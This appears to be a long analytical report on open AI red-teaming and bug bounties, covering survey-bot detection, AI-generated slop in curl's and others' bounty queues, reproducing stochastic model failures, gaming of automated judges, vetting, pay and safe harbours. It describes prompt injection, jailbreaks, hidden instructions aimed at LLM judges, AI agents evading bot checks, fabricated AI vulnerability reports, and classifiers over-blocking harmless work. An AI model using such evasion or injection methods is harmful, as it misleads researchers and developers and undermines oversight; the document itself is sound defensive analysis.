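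The best single test measured how people typed. Six agents built by experts who hadn't seen the survey failed it every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all five tests and could practise on them, was never caught, though it didn't have to face one of them. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that someone doing surveys for money would lose by using such an agent, but a saboteur can accept a loss. At $6.23 each, the 52 respondents in Westwood's most demanding case would cost $324, plus whatever it took to get the accounts onto the panel.

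Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found even less AI. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify this because Prolific had not released its detection tool. The study's lead researcher thought the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts because they were worse than what modern chatbots write.

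Today's low rates may not last, because the agents are becoming cheaper and easier to set up. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, three of which ran on the researchers' own computer for only the cost of electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. The agents differed most from real people in their written answers, especially the three that ran locally. A voting website may have no written answers to check, because a participant may submit only a click.

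Checking everything a participant writes can help somewhat. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors could barely distinguish surveys completed by AI agents from human ones. Combining four cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, a strict filter would still remove many honest people.

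### Proof-of-personhood credentials

A proof-of-personhood credential would let people show a website that they are real and have not already registered, ideally without giving their names. It would supply the trusted authority that Douceur found missing. An attacker would then need a willing or deceived person for every account and could no longer create a majority with software alone. Organisers using the influence limiter could also set *n* to a realistic number of fake accounts and so ignore less of what newcomers contribute.

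Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect support for identity checks. They found that companies with low failure rates enrol people through procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. These companies may also differ in other ways, such as pay, so identity checks may not explain the whole gap. Westwood also argues for verification, saying in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that "the technology exists to verify real human participation" and only the will to use it is missing.

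His own paper is more cautious. It warns that identity checks raise serious privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects, and still don't guarantee that the verified person gives the answers. Volunteers testing an AI may also not want a record linking them to hundreds of questions about weapons. A credential that hides the holder's name from the website would reduce this risk, but the issuer would still have to check who people are. Selvam and colleagues add that stricter checks exclude legitimate contributors. People without the right documents or phone are the most likely to be excluded, and an open test may particularly need their knowledge of other languages and circumstances.

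Credentials are more useful for votes and training feedback than for reports of flaws, because a developer can reproduce a flaw no matter who reported it. In a vote, a credential guarantees only that each account has a person behind it. The 61 liars who outvoted 100 honest raters could all be real people with valid credentials.

Credential holders could also rent out their accounts or let an AI answer for them. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by having a person help commercial agents through the survey. A third of the runs with one agent, ChatGPT Atlas, passed every test, although a flaw in the survey's design may have made this easier. Those runs would also have passed a credential check, because a real person was there to complete it.

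## How do organisers sort real flaws from worthless reports?

Somebody has to check each reported flaw, and a worthless report can take as long as a good one. The time triage takes for each vulnerability found therefore depends heavily on the confirmation rate, the share of reports that prove to describe a real vulnerability. A team reads about seven reports per vulnerability at a rate of 15%, and twenty at 5%. If each report takes three hours of staff time, that is 20 hours per vulnerability at the higher rate and 60 at the lower.

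Three hours is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the work of reviewing reports at curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions. Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all their curl time for the week. A saboteur could do this damage without any skill. Nothing suggests that anyone did so at curl, and many of the people who sent bad reports seemed to want money or to believe they were helping, but the reviewers would have had the same work to do whatever the motive.

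### Seven years of reports to curl

curl is ordinary software, but its records are unusually full, because Stenberg writes about the reports in detail and publishes the invalid ones along with the valid ones. The project opened its bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes. By the time the bounty closed, it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

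In the early years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. Stenberg says the rate began to fall in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 it dropped below 5%. People had begun to send "AI slop", reports written and often made up by a language model. One example in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) cites a nonexistent function and an invented crash. In May 2025 he began asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent slop. In his announcement, which Willison quotes, he added that curl had not yet received one valid report made with AI's help.

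The bans did not stop the worthless reports. By July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports were obvious AI slop and 5% described real flaws. The rest were wrong or irrelevant in less obvious ways, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of their authors too.

curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Fewer reports came in, though some were still slop. GitHub turned out to be a poor tool for triage. For example, the team could not publish invalid reports, label them, or discuss them out of the reporter's sight. curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payment, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*.

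On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmation rate had recovered to 15% or 16%. Slop was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day and had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, a project record. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on reports.

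As quality improved, the time spent per vulnerability fell from 60 hours to 20, assuming three hours per report. But the weekly total doubled, from roughly 10 hours to 21, because there were twice as many reports. Three hours was probably also too low by then. In his October slides, Stenberg estimated that each report takes hours to days, and noted that better reports take longer. A reviewer can dismiss an invented function as soon as a search fails to find it, but a subtle and accurate claim needs careful study. Somebody then has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, and publish a warning.

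The team accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up. He did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the delay, but he would have been surprised if they had. The relief was brief, as the team had an extensive queue again by early September.

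In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. One was the first since 2023 to be rated HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four severity levels. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to that server. A team that ignored AI-assisted reports would have missed this flaw, because a researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning service. The report included everything needed to reproduce it.

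Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to spread the work among more people, since anyone can now help assess a report or improve a fix. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below HIGH severity, so the team now has few reports to handle in private. A reporter could publish a serious flaw by mistake, but Stenberg says researchers almost never understate their findings.

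### Google and Apple

Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software on 1 October 2026. The programme had paid for reports of flaws in projects such as the programming language Go. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

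In June 2026, Apple instead capped the number of reports one researcher can have open and introduced a 30-day waiting period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that amateurs using AI had sent in many poor reports, some about vulnerabilities that did not exist, and that valid reports were getting lost among them. Apple relies mainly on people to check reports, though it also uses AI to process them.

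### Did ending payment help?

curl changed its payment rules at about the same time as AI tools improved, so its recovery alone cannot show which of the two was responsible.

| Period | Payment | Where people reported | Volume | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half of 2025's | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | High | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower | Not published |
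| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice 2025's | 15–16% |

The numbers of reports are more informative than the rates. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and five were real. If ending payment had only kept worthless reports away, the same five would have remained, and a rate of 15% would have meant about 33 reports in total. Instead, curl received about 200 over an equally long period in spring 2026, and about 31 were real. Ending payment does not make people find six times as many vulnerabilities, so most of this increase must come from better tools or more people using them.

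Other projects saw the same change without following curl's rules. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works with the Linux kernel's security team. About two years earlier, that team received two or three reports a week. AI slop then raised the number to about ten a week. In early 2026 the team was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. People from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

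Skilled users were also getting useful results from AI tools before curl stopped paying bounties. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (17 October 2025) reported that the team had finished checking 809 possible problems found by the tools ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were genuine, and the team had fixed them. Not all of these were vulnerabilities, so the figure isn't comparable with the rate for bounty reports.

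Payment probably still increased the number of junk reports. By autumn 2026 everybody had access to better tools, yet Google's paid programme was still receiving mostly invalid reports, while made-up reports to curl had practically stopped. The security company Sophos, which also pays for reports, writes in *bug bounties in the mythos era* that AI has made its already low ratio of valid to invalid reports much worse. But HackerOne's figures for 2025 show no meaningful increase in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three open-source projects that also paid, so payment alone does not cause a surge in reports. The difference between Google and curl may also have other causes, since curl publicly ridicules people who send slop and Google may be a more tempting target.

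Stenberg doubted in August 2025 that dropping the bounty would change much. The best test would be for curl to pay bounties again for a few months and change nothing else, but its overworked team has little reason to try it.

### Four kinds of unwanted report

Fabricated reports describe flaws that do not exist. Careless automation is more common among sincere people, who run a tool and forward its output without checking it or understanding the program. The output may be partly right, so it takes longer to dismiss than a fabricated report. A rule against lying does little to stop them because they don't think they are lying.

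Tarreau says the Linux team now receives reports of the same bug from two people every day, which had never happened before. Each duplicate takes time to handle, but it also shows that an attacker with a similar tool could probably find the flaw. Teams can also use duplicates to estimate how many flaws there are in total. If one group finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and ten are the same, the total is probably around 60 (30 × 20 ÷ 10). The estimate will be too low if both groups use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

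The largest group at curl now consists of reports that are true but minor. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 findings in one email, calling one of them a MEDIUM vulnerability and the rest LOW. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all LOW | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

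Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, which is accurate by any normal standard. The one that was completely wrong recommended replacing safe code with code that would have created the flaw it described. The reports also gave the maintainers days of work, mostly on problems no user had ever encountered. Among ordinary reports earlier in the year, about 43% described a bug that was not a vulnerability.

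Finding such problems now costs much less than assessing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security products and may have picked a dramatic case, but reviewing would still cost far more than scanning if the ratio were a tenth as large.

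### Reproducing a failure in an AI system

Reports about an AI system's behaviour are harder to check because models answer partly at random. A reporter can try a prompt many times and submit only the reply that went wrong. If a prompt works by luck once in 200 attempts, a person who sends it 1,000 times will collect about five genuine records of it working. Reviewers therefore have to run the prompt themselves and should not count the reporter's successes.

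They then need a threshold, such as OpenAI's rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time. The table shows how an attack's chance of passing depends on its true success rate and how many times reviewers run it.

| True success rate | 1 run | 10 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 70% | 70% | 95% | 99.8% |

A single run of a reported attack is not much better than chance as a test, while ten runs are enough for most clear cases. More runs do not help when the attack's true success rate is exactly 50%, so there will always be some disputes. Organisers can limit them by fixing the number of runs in advance, so that a disappointed reporter cannot keep asking for another set until one passes.

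A high threshold also excludes failures that matter. An attack that works one time in ten does not qualify, but an attacker who can try it seven times has a better than even chance of success. A harmful reply that occurs once in 1,000 ordinary conversations would occur about 1,000 times a day on a service with a million daily conversations, yet reviewers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Organisers would therefore do better to set a lower threshold for attacks that are easy to repeat or could do great harm than to use one threshold for all reports.

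Repeated runs are only useful if the conditions match the reporter's. The reviewer needs to know which version of the model the reporter used, with what settings, and which files or tools it had access to. Long conversations are especially hard to repeat because the model's second reply may differ from the one the reporter saw, and then the reporter's third message no longer makes sense. A reviewer can paste in the original conversation and regenerate only the last reply, which tests whether the final step recurs. To test whether the whole method works, somebody has to start again and adapt to the model's answers, so the result depends partly on that person's skill.

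### Deciding what counts as harmful

People may disagree about whether a reply is harmful even if it recurs every time. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of prompts for attacking language models. They argue that testers partly define harm through the prompts, categories and measures they choose. Four widely used collections each define harm differently, so a reply could count as a failure in one and not in another. One relies on people's preferences between replies, another on whether the model broke its own safety rules, a third on whether a jailbreak produced unsafe output, and the last on a standard list of harms.

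The interviews also suggest that testers with different professional backgrounds work differently, with some exploring openly and others sorting outputs into classes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that harm can arise over several turns of a conversation or depend on language and culture. A reviewer who reads only one translated reply could easily miss such harm.

Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. curl's team often disagrees with the assessments of both people and AI tools about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In February 2026, one reporter appealed one of the team's decisions to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A project can also change its confirmation rate by changing its definition of a vulnerability. curl has raised its requirements for a LOW vulnerability, so the 11% rate among Anthropic's findings cannot fairly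 be compared with the spring's 15% or 16%.

Organisers can at least make two separate decisions, first checking whether the output recurs and then judging it against rules that participants could read beforehand. If the output recurs but no rule covers it, the report may have revealed a gap in the rules. Marking the report invalid would discard the kind of unexpected flaw the organisers opened the test to find.

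### Automated judges and how contestants exploit them

Large competitions rely on automated judges, and when successes are rare, even an accurate judge can approve many failures relative to real successes. Suppose that contestants make 100,000 attempts and 2,000 succeed. A judge that recognises 95% of the successes and wrongly accepts 1% of the failures will approve 1,900 real successes and 980 false ones. About a third of the approved attempts would be worthless, although the judge was right about 99% of the time.

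Contestants can make this much worse, because they see which attempts score and repeat them. They have an incentive to search for gaps in the judge's rules, and one gap can produce hundreds of false successes. This has already happened on a small scale in the competition where repeating "week-end" counted as speaking French, and in Anthropic's bounty, where very long answers accidentally earned points. Contestants can do this without being dishonest, since looking for the judge's weak points is a reasonable way to play when the judge is their only definition of success.

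Contestants can influence the replies that a language-model judge reads, so they could try to manipulate the judge with instructions hidden in a reply, just as they manipulate the model under test. A program that checks only the agent's actions is much less exposed to this.

Organisers can use one judge to give contestants quick feedback and a different one, which contestants cannot query, to decide the final score. They can also have people check every result before paying for it. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, so organisers should read a random sample of the accepted attempts. If ten out of 100 were wrongly accepted, the share among all accepted attempts is probably between about 5% and 18%. That estimate is too rough for ranking two similar models, but it is enough to show whether the judge has a serious problem.

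### Remedies at intake

**Required reproduction steps.** Requiring a working demonstration is a good defence against invented flaws, because a fabricated crash will not happen when somebody runs the code. But a demonstration is now a weaker sign of effort. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that making one used to be complicated and now takes a prompt or two. The requirement also does not filter out duplicates or minor bugs, which are real and reproducible. In March 2026, Google began asking for better proof for some projects, such as reproducing the flaw in its automated testing system OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). It still had to pause the programme about six months later.

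This remedy may work better for AI systems. A form could require the exact prompt and settings, and software could then run the prompt 20 times before anyone read the report. This would remove most lucky results with little effort, leaving people to judge whether the output was harmful.

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects their report. This matters to established researchers, but a newcomer can open another account. Stenberg wanted to require a minimum score for submissions, but found that HackerOne had no such setting. A strict minimum would also shut out a newcomer with one excellent finding. As a compromise, GitHub's bounty has separate tiers for verified researchers and everyone else, which lets organisers read the verified researchers' reports first while still accepting others.

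**Deposits.** A reporter could pay a deposit and get it back if the report proves to be real. Suppose the reward is *R*, the deposit is *D*, and the reporter has a probability *p* of being right. Ignoring the effort involved, someone who cares only about money will submit if

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

curl paid an average of roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. At that reward, a deposit of about $60 would deter people who are right 5% of the time, while those who are right 15% of the time would accept anything up to about $200. In theory, a deposit of $100 would therefore keep the better group and discourage the worse one. But many senders of bad reports believe that they are right, so a deposit might teach them only after they had lost one. A saboteur might think $100 a fair price for wasting several hours of an expert's time. And where there is no reward, even a very good researcher can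 only lose money.

Stenberg has considered deposits and rejected them for now. Handling international payments and disputed charges would create more work for the team, and some people with real findings would be unable or unwilling to pay. curl has never tried deposits, so its experience does not show whether they work.

**Submission limits.** A cap on reports encourages people to send their best findings first. As with a cap on votes, people with several accounts can get around it, and it restricts the most productive contributors along with the careless ones. Bynario, a security company with seven staff, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in Apple's macOS in three weeks. After Bynario had submitted five reports in 2026, Apple's limit stopped it from submitting a flaw that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times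 took up the story.

eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* argues for a faster route for serious reports, based on whether the flaw can be reproduced and on the researcher's record. That seems sensible, provided that someone monitors it. Reporters often exaggerate, so if the route relied on their own severity ratings, everyone would use it.

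**AI triage.** HackerOne now offers automated agents to check incoming findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. An organiser judging such a system needs to know what share of worthless reports it removes and what share of real ones it loses. Suppose it removes 80% of the worthless reports and 10% of the real ones. If 5 of 100 reports are real, it would pass on 19 worthless reports and, on average, 4.5 real ones. If each report takes three hours to check, staff would spend about 70 hours instead of 300.

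That is a large saving, but one in ten real vulnerabilities would be missed, and it might be the serious one. AI is probably better at checking whether a flaw reproduces than at judging how much it matters. Anthropic's scanner classified all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities, and curl's team agreed with five. An organiser could therefore use AI to rank the reports without rejecting any, and have people read a random sample from the bottom of the ranking. Repeatedly finding real flaws in that sample would mean the ranking is wrong.

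## Who should be admitted, what should be paid and what kept secret?

Organisers can reduce both worthless reports and leaks by choosing who takes part. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons, but only to people they have approved beforehand. Google does not pay for jailbreaks at all. Vetting keeps out some saboteurs, but also some of the people an open test is meant to attract. It usually comes with secrecy that makes the results hard to check.

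### Four bounty programmes

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. Its Bio Bounty Program, which pays for universal jailbreaks on dangerous biology, is private. On 9 July, OpenAI turned the Bio Bounty from a short contest into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, an undated help page, sets out similar terms for a private programme on HackerOne. Google's programme covers its AI products in general. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the rules for Google's programme in October 2025.

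| | OpenAI, public | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Public | Application giving name, affiliation and experience | Application, then invitation | Public |
| Scope | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways around account controls | Universal jailbreaks | New universal jailbreaks | Security flaws and abuse, but no jailbreaks |
| Proof | Hijacking must work at least half the time | Success in a preset challenge | Detailed answers to a confidential set of questions | Enough detail for staff to reproduce the flaw |
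| Top reward | Not in the announcement | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Secrecy | None in the announcement | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks | Reasonable notice before publication |

Google's lower figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and the higher one from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The disclosure rule is older, and Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained it in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which also reported the programme's first results. Google had received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to make a change.

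Brown and Jaycox also give three reasons for leaving out jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its harm is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but staff cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have an endless number of jailbreaks. OpenAI once took a similar view. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that in 2023 the company excluded model safety problems because they were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly.

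Duplicates are a real difficulty for any programme that pays per finding. The point about sessions is weak when the subject is weapons, because the people harmed would not be the ones using the chatbot. Developers seem to accept this for the worst cases. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute listed only Anthropic, out of seven developers, as paying for universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened the same month.

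Google asks people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the problem. This makes the problem easier to reproduce, but the person who reports it earns nothing. Google also uses these reports for safety training, so it needs to check each one before adding it to the training data, where a false report could do more damage than in a bounty queue.

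### Reasons to vet participants

A participant who beats one of the biological challenges has obtained dangerous information and has a method for getting more. If the participant publishes the method, the developer may not be able to fix the problem quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Even the list of questions is sensitive, because it shows what the developer thinks a weapon-maker would need to know.

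Bounties can also train attackers at the organiser's expense. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers, and it grades their answers for accuracy and detail. Somebody could practise a method there and use it elsewhere without submitting it. Anthropic forbids other uses of the free access, but some people in its earlier bounties seem to have broken this rule.

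Some reasons for vetting are unrelated to danger. In May 2025, when Anthropic invited testers to attack unreleased classifiers, it explained that a limited group would let staff answer submissions promptly (Anthropic, 2025). Vetting can also let testers do work that would otherwise be blocked. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, block penetration testing and bug hunting because criminals use the same techniques. Anthropic expects to keep blocking them until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

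An application form is a weak test of intention. It discourages casual trolls, and a signed agreement lets the company sue anyone who breaks it, but a saboteur with a good CV can pass. Rejected applicants can still attack the public version of the model. Vetting therefore protects only what participants can access and the public can't, such as the questions, the grading and any unreleased systems. If a test offers none of these, there is much less reason to vet.

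### Reasons to keep the door open

Organisers who select people by affiliation and experience will mostly get people like those they already know. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while others applied and heard nothing. These impressions come from informal conversations among people already doing such research, so they may not be typical. But in Gray Swan's competition of late 2025, four of the five most general families of attack were each found by one participant, and an application form probably would not have picked out all of those people. Gray Swan still runs public contests, and the latest has $300,000 in prize money, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

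A separate objection to secrecy is that a developer can bury what testers find. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks qualify by its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants need permission to describe a jailbreak even after it is fixed. If the company wrongly rejected a serious finding, the finder could not ask outsiders for a second opinion. There is no evidence that it has done this, and its researchers have published the number of serious weaknesses found in four successive systems. Google's rule, which Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence", is better on this point. Finders must give Google time to fix a flaw, but Google does not try to control what they publish afterwards.

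The launch of Fable 5 shows why outsiders might want more than a developer's own account. Anthropic reported that government, private and internal teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards against cyberattacks without finding a universal jailbreak. Later that month, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described the safeguards as bypassed. Both can be true, because a jailbreak may unblock one task and leave the rest blocked. Without details of the jailbreak, a reader cannot tell how serious it was.

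Researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and a less restricted sister model on 12 June. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Its improved classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

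A company that can lose a product for almost three weeks over a finding it considers minor has a strong reason to keep findings private. That risk also gives a rival or saboteur a reason to exaggerate findings. Nothing suggests that Amazon did this, and it is now helping Anthropic draft a common scale of severity. Such a scale could protect both sides, as long as someone other than the developer can check the score.

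### A critique of the current bounties

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that all these programmes are too narrow. It objects to the exclusion of most jailbreaks and to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time, since a terrorist group would need only one success. It also claims that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum.

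Some of the post's details are wrong or out of date. OpenAI announced the public programme in March 2026. The post's date, July 2025, is when OpenAI opened the biological bounty for ChatGPT agent. If the six rewards all came after March, they cover about three months, which is much less damning than six in almost a year. OpenAI's announcement gives no payment totals to check the other figures against. The post's $20,000 maximum for Google leaves out the bonuses. The post also says OpenAI's biological bounty pays $25,000 and objects that it lasts only about three months, but OpenAI changed both terms in July.

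Six rewards would be hard to interpret even if the number were correct. The systems might be robust (the most likely explanation, according to the post), few people might have taken part, or OpenAI might have rejected good reports to save money. The post's best suggestion is that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, but leave out anything an attacker could use. Adding the numbers of reports received and active participants would show which explanation fits. This would take little effort and would not require OpenAI to admit anyone new.

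### What pay encourages people to do

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who got all ten questions answered with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. A partial result could earn only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the prize for the first complete success but reduced the questions to five. The July announcement doesn't mention being first and also leaves partial awards to OpenAI's discretion.

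A large prize for a complete jailbreak gives participants a reason to hoard partial ones. Suppose a programme pays $50,000 to the first person who gets all five questions answered, and about $5,000 for a partial result. A participant has a method that works on three questions and can do one of three things:

- **Report it now.** The participant receives the partial award.
- **Hold it for a month.** There is a 30% chance of completing the method before anyone else does. If that fails, there is an even chance that the partial result is still new and still works.
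- **Sell it.** A buyer offers $20,000, but there is a one-in-four chance that the sale comes to light and costs the participant $30,000 in future bounties.

Under the existing rules, holding is worth 0.3 × $50,000 + 0.7 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $16,750 on average. The second column shows what happens if the programme instead pays $10,000 for each question answered.

| Choice | One large prize | $10,000 per question |
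|---|---|---|
| Report now | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Hold for a month | $16,750 | $25,500 |
| Sell | $12,500 | $12,500 |

These figures are all assumptions, but under the single prize, holding is much better than reporting and would remain better unless the chance of finishing first fell below about 5%. With payment per question, reporting at once is best, and the developer learns about the weakness a month earlier. Paying per question costs more because several people may earn money for incomplete methods. A fixed scale also helps participants more than discretionary awards do, since someone who cannot predict the partial award may assume it will be small.

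The calculation covers only money. Many testers would never sell a jailbreak to a criminal, and a saboteur who wants the weakness to stay open would not report it for $30,000. Better pay mainly affects people in between, who are willing to help but want to be paid properly.

Paying for every valid report removes the reason to wait but rewards volume, so participants may split one flaw into several reports or forward everything a scanning tool produces in the hope that something qualifies. Google paused its open-source bounty in October 2026 because it received so many automated reports, which suggests how serious this problem can become. However, curl's experience shows that better tools also increase the number of reports when nobody pays for them.

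Some companies are trying to pay for quality. Under new terms for OpenAI's conventional security bounty, described by Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, especially good reports earn a multiple of the basic reward. A report might qualify, for example, by including a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug. Researchers also earn larger bonuses as they move up five loyalty tiers. Google has instead quadrupled the basic rates for flaws in how its Chrome browser handles memory and is concentrating on complex ones, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*.

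Loyalty bonuses have the useful side effect of giving established researchers more to lose if they cheat. But the size of rewards also affects which programme people choose. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw, more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak on biology, so someone who could look for either has a financial reason to look for the security flaw.

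Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks would be a bad basis for pay, at least in its present form, because a finder could earn more by leaking the method. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. On the last point, a method scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public. That makes sense for the scale's intended use, which is deciding how urgently to respond.

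### Legal protection for honest testers

People who test a chatbot's safeguards outside a bounty programme often break the developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Companies could also sue under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research. Malicious users break the rules anyway, so the threat may deter honest testers more than hostile ones.

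Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments to people who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them. The technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and to offer an appeal if the developer does. Neither commitment protects anyone from criminal prosecution. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop bringing charges for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but AI safety testing does not always count as security research.

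Safe harbour protection depends on what testers do, which can be investigated afterwards, so the developer does not have to guess their motives in advance. Testers must stay within the permitted systems, avoid disrupting them or harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Suppose two people discover the same prompt injection, which makes an email assistant reveal a stranger's messages. One stops at once, reports it and deletes the messages. The other copies more inboxes and demands money. The safe harbour covers only the first person.

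Somebody still has to decide whether a tester followed the rules. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves, so a tester was protected only as long as the company approved. Longpre and colleagues want independent review, with universities or nonprofits approving researchers in advance or hearing appeals later. An institution that approved researchers would be responsible for any misuse through its access keys, which would give it a reason to choose carefully, but it might also be too cautious and favour its own staff.

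Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action, relaxes some of its terms of service for the research, and supports testers if a third party pursues them over their research. Under HackerOne's guidance, extortion is not protected, and companies should not decide alone what counts as good faith and may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

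These terms deal with Anthropic's and Meta's old reservation, but companies must opt in to them, whereas HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for conventional security by default. The announcement names Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that had adopted the new terms. It also contains no specific promise about suspended accounts, which are a likelier problem than a lawsuit for many testers.

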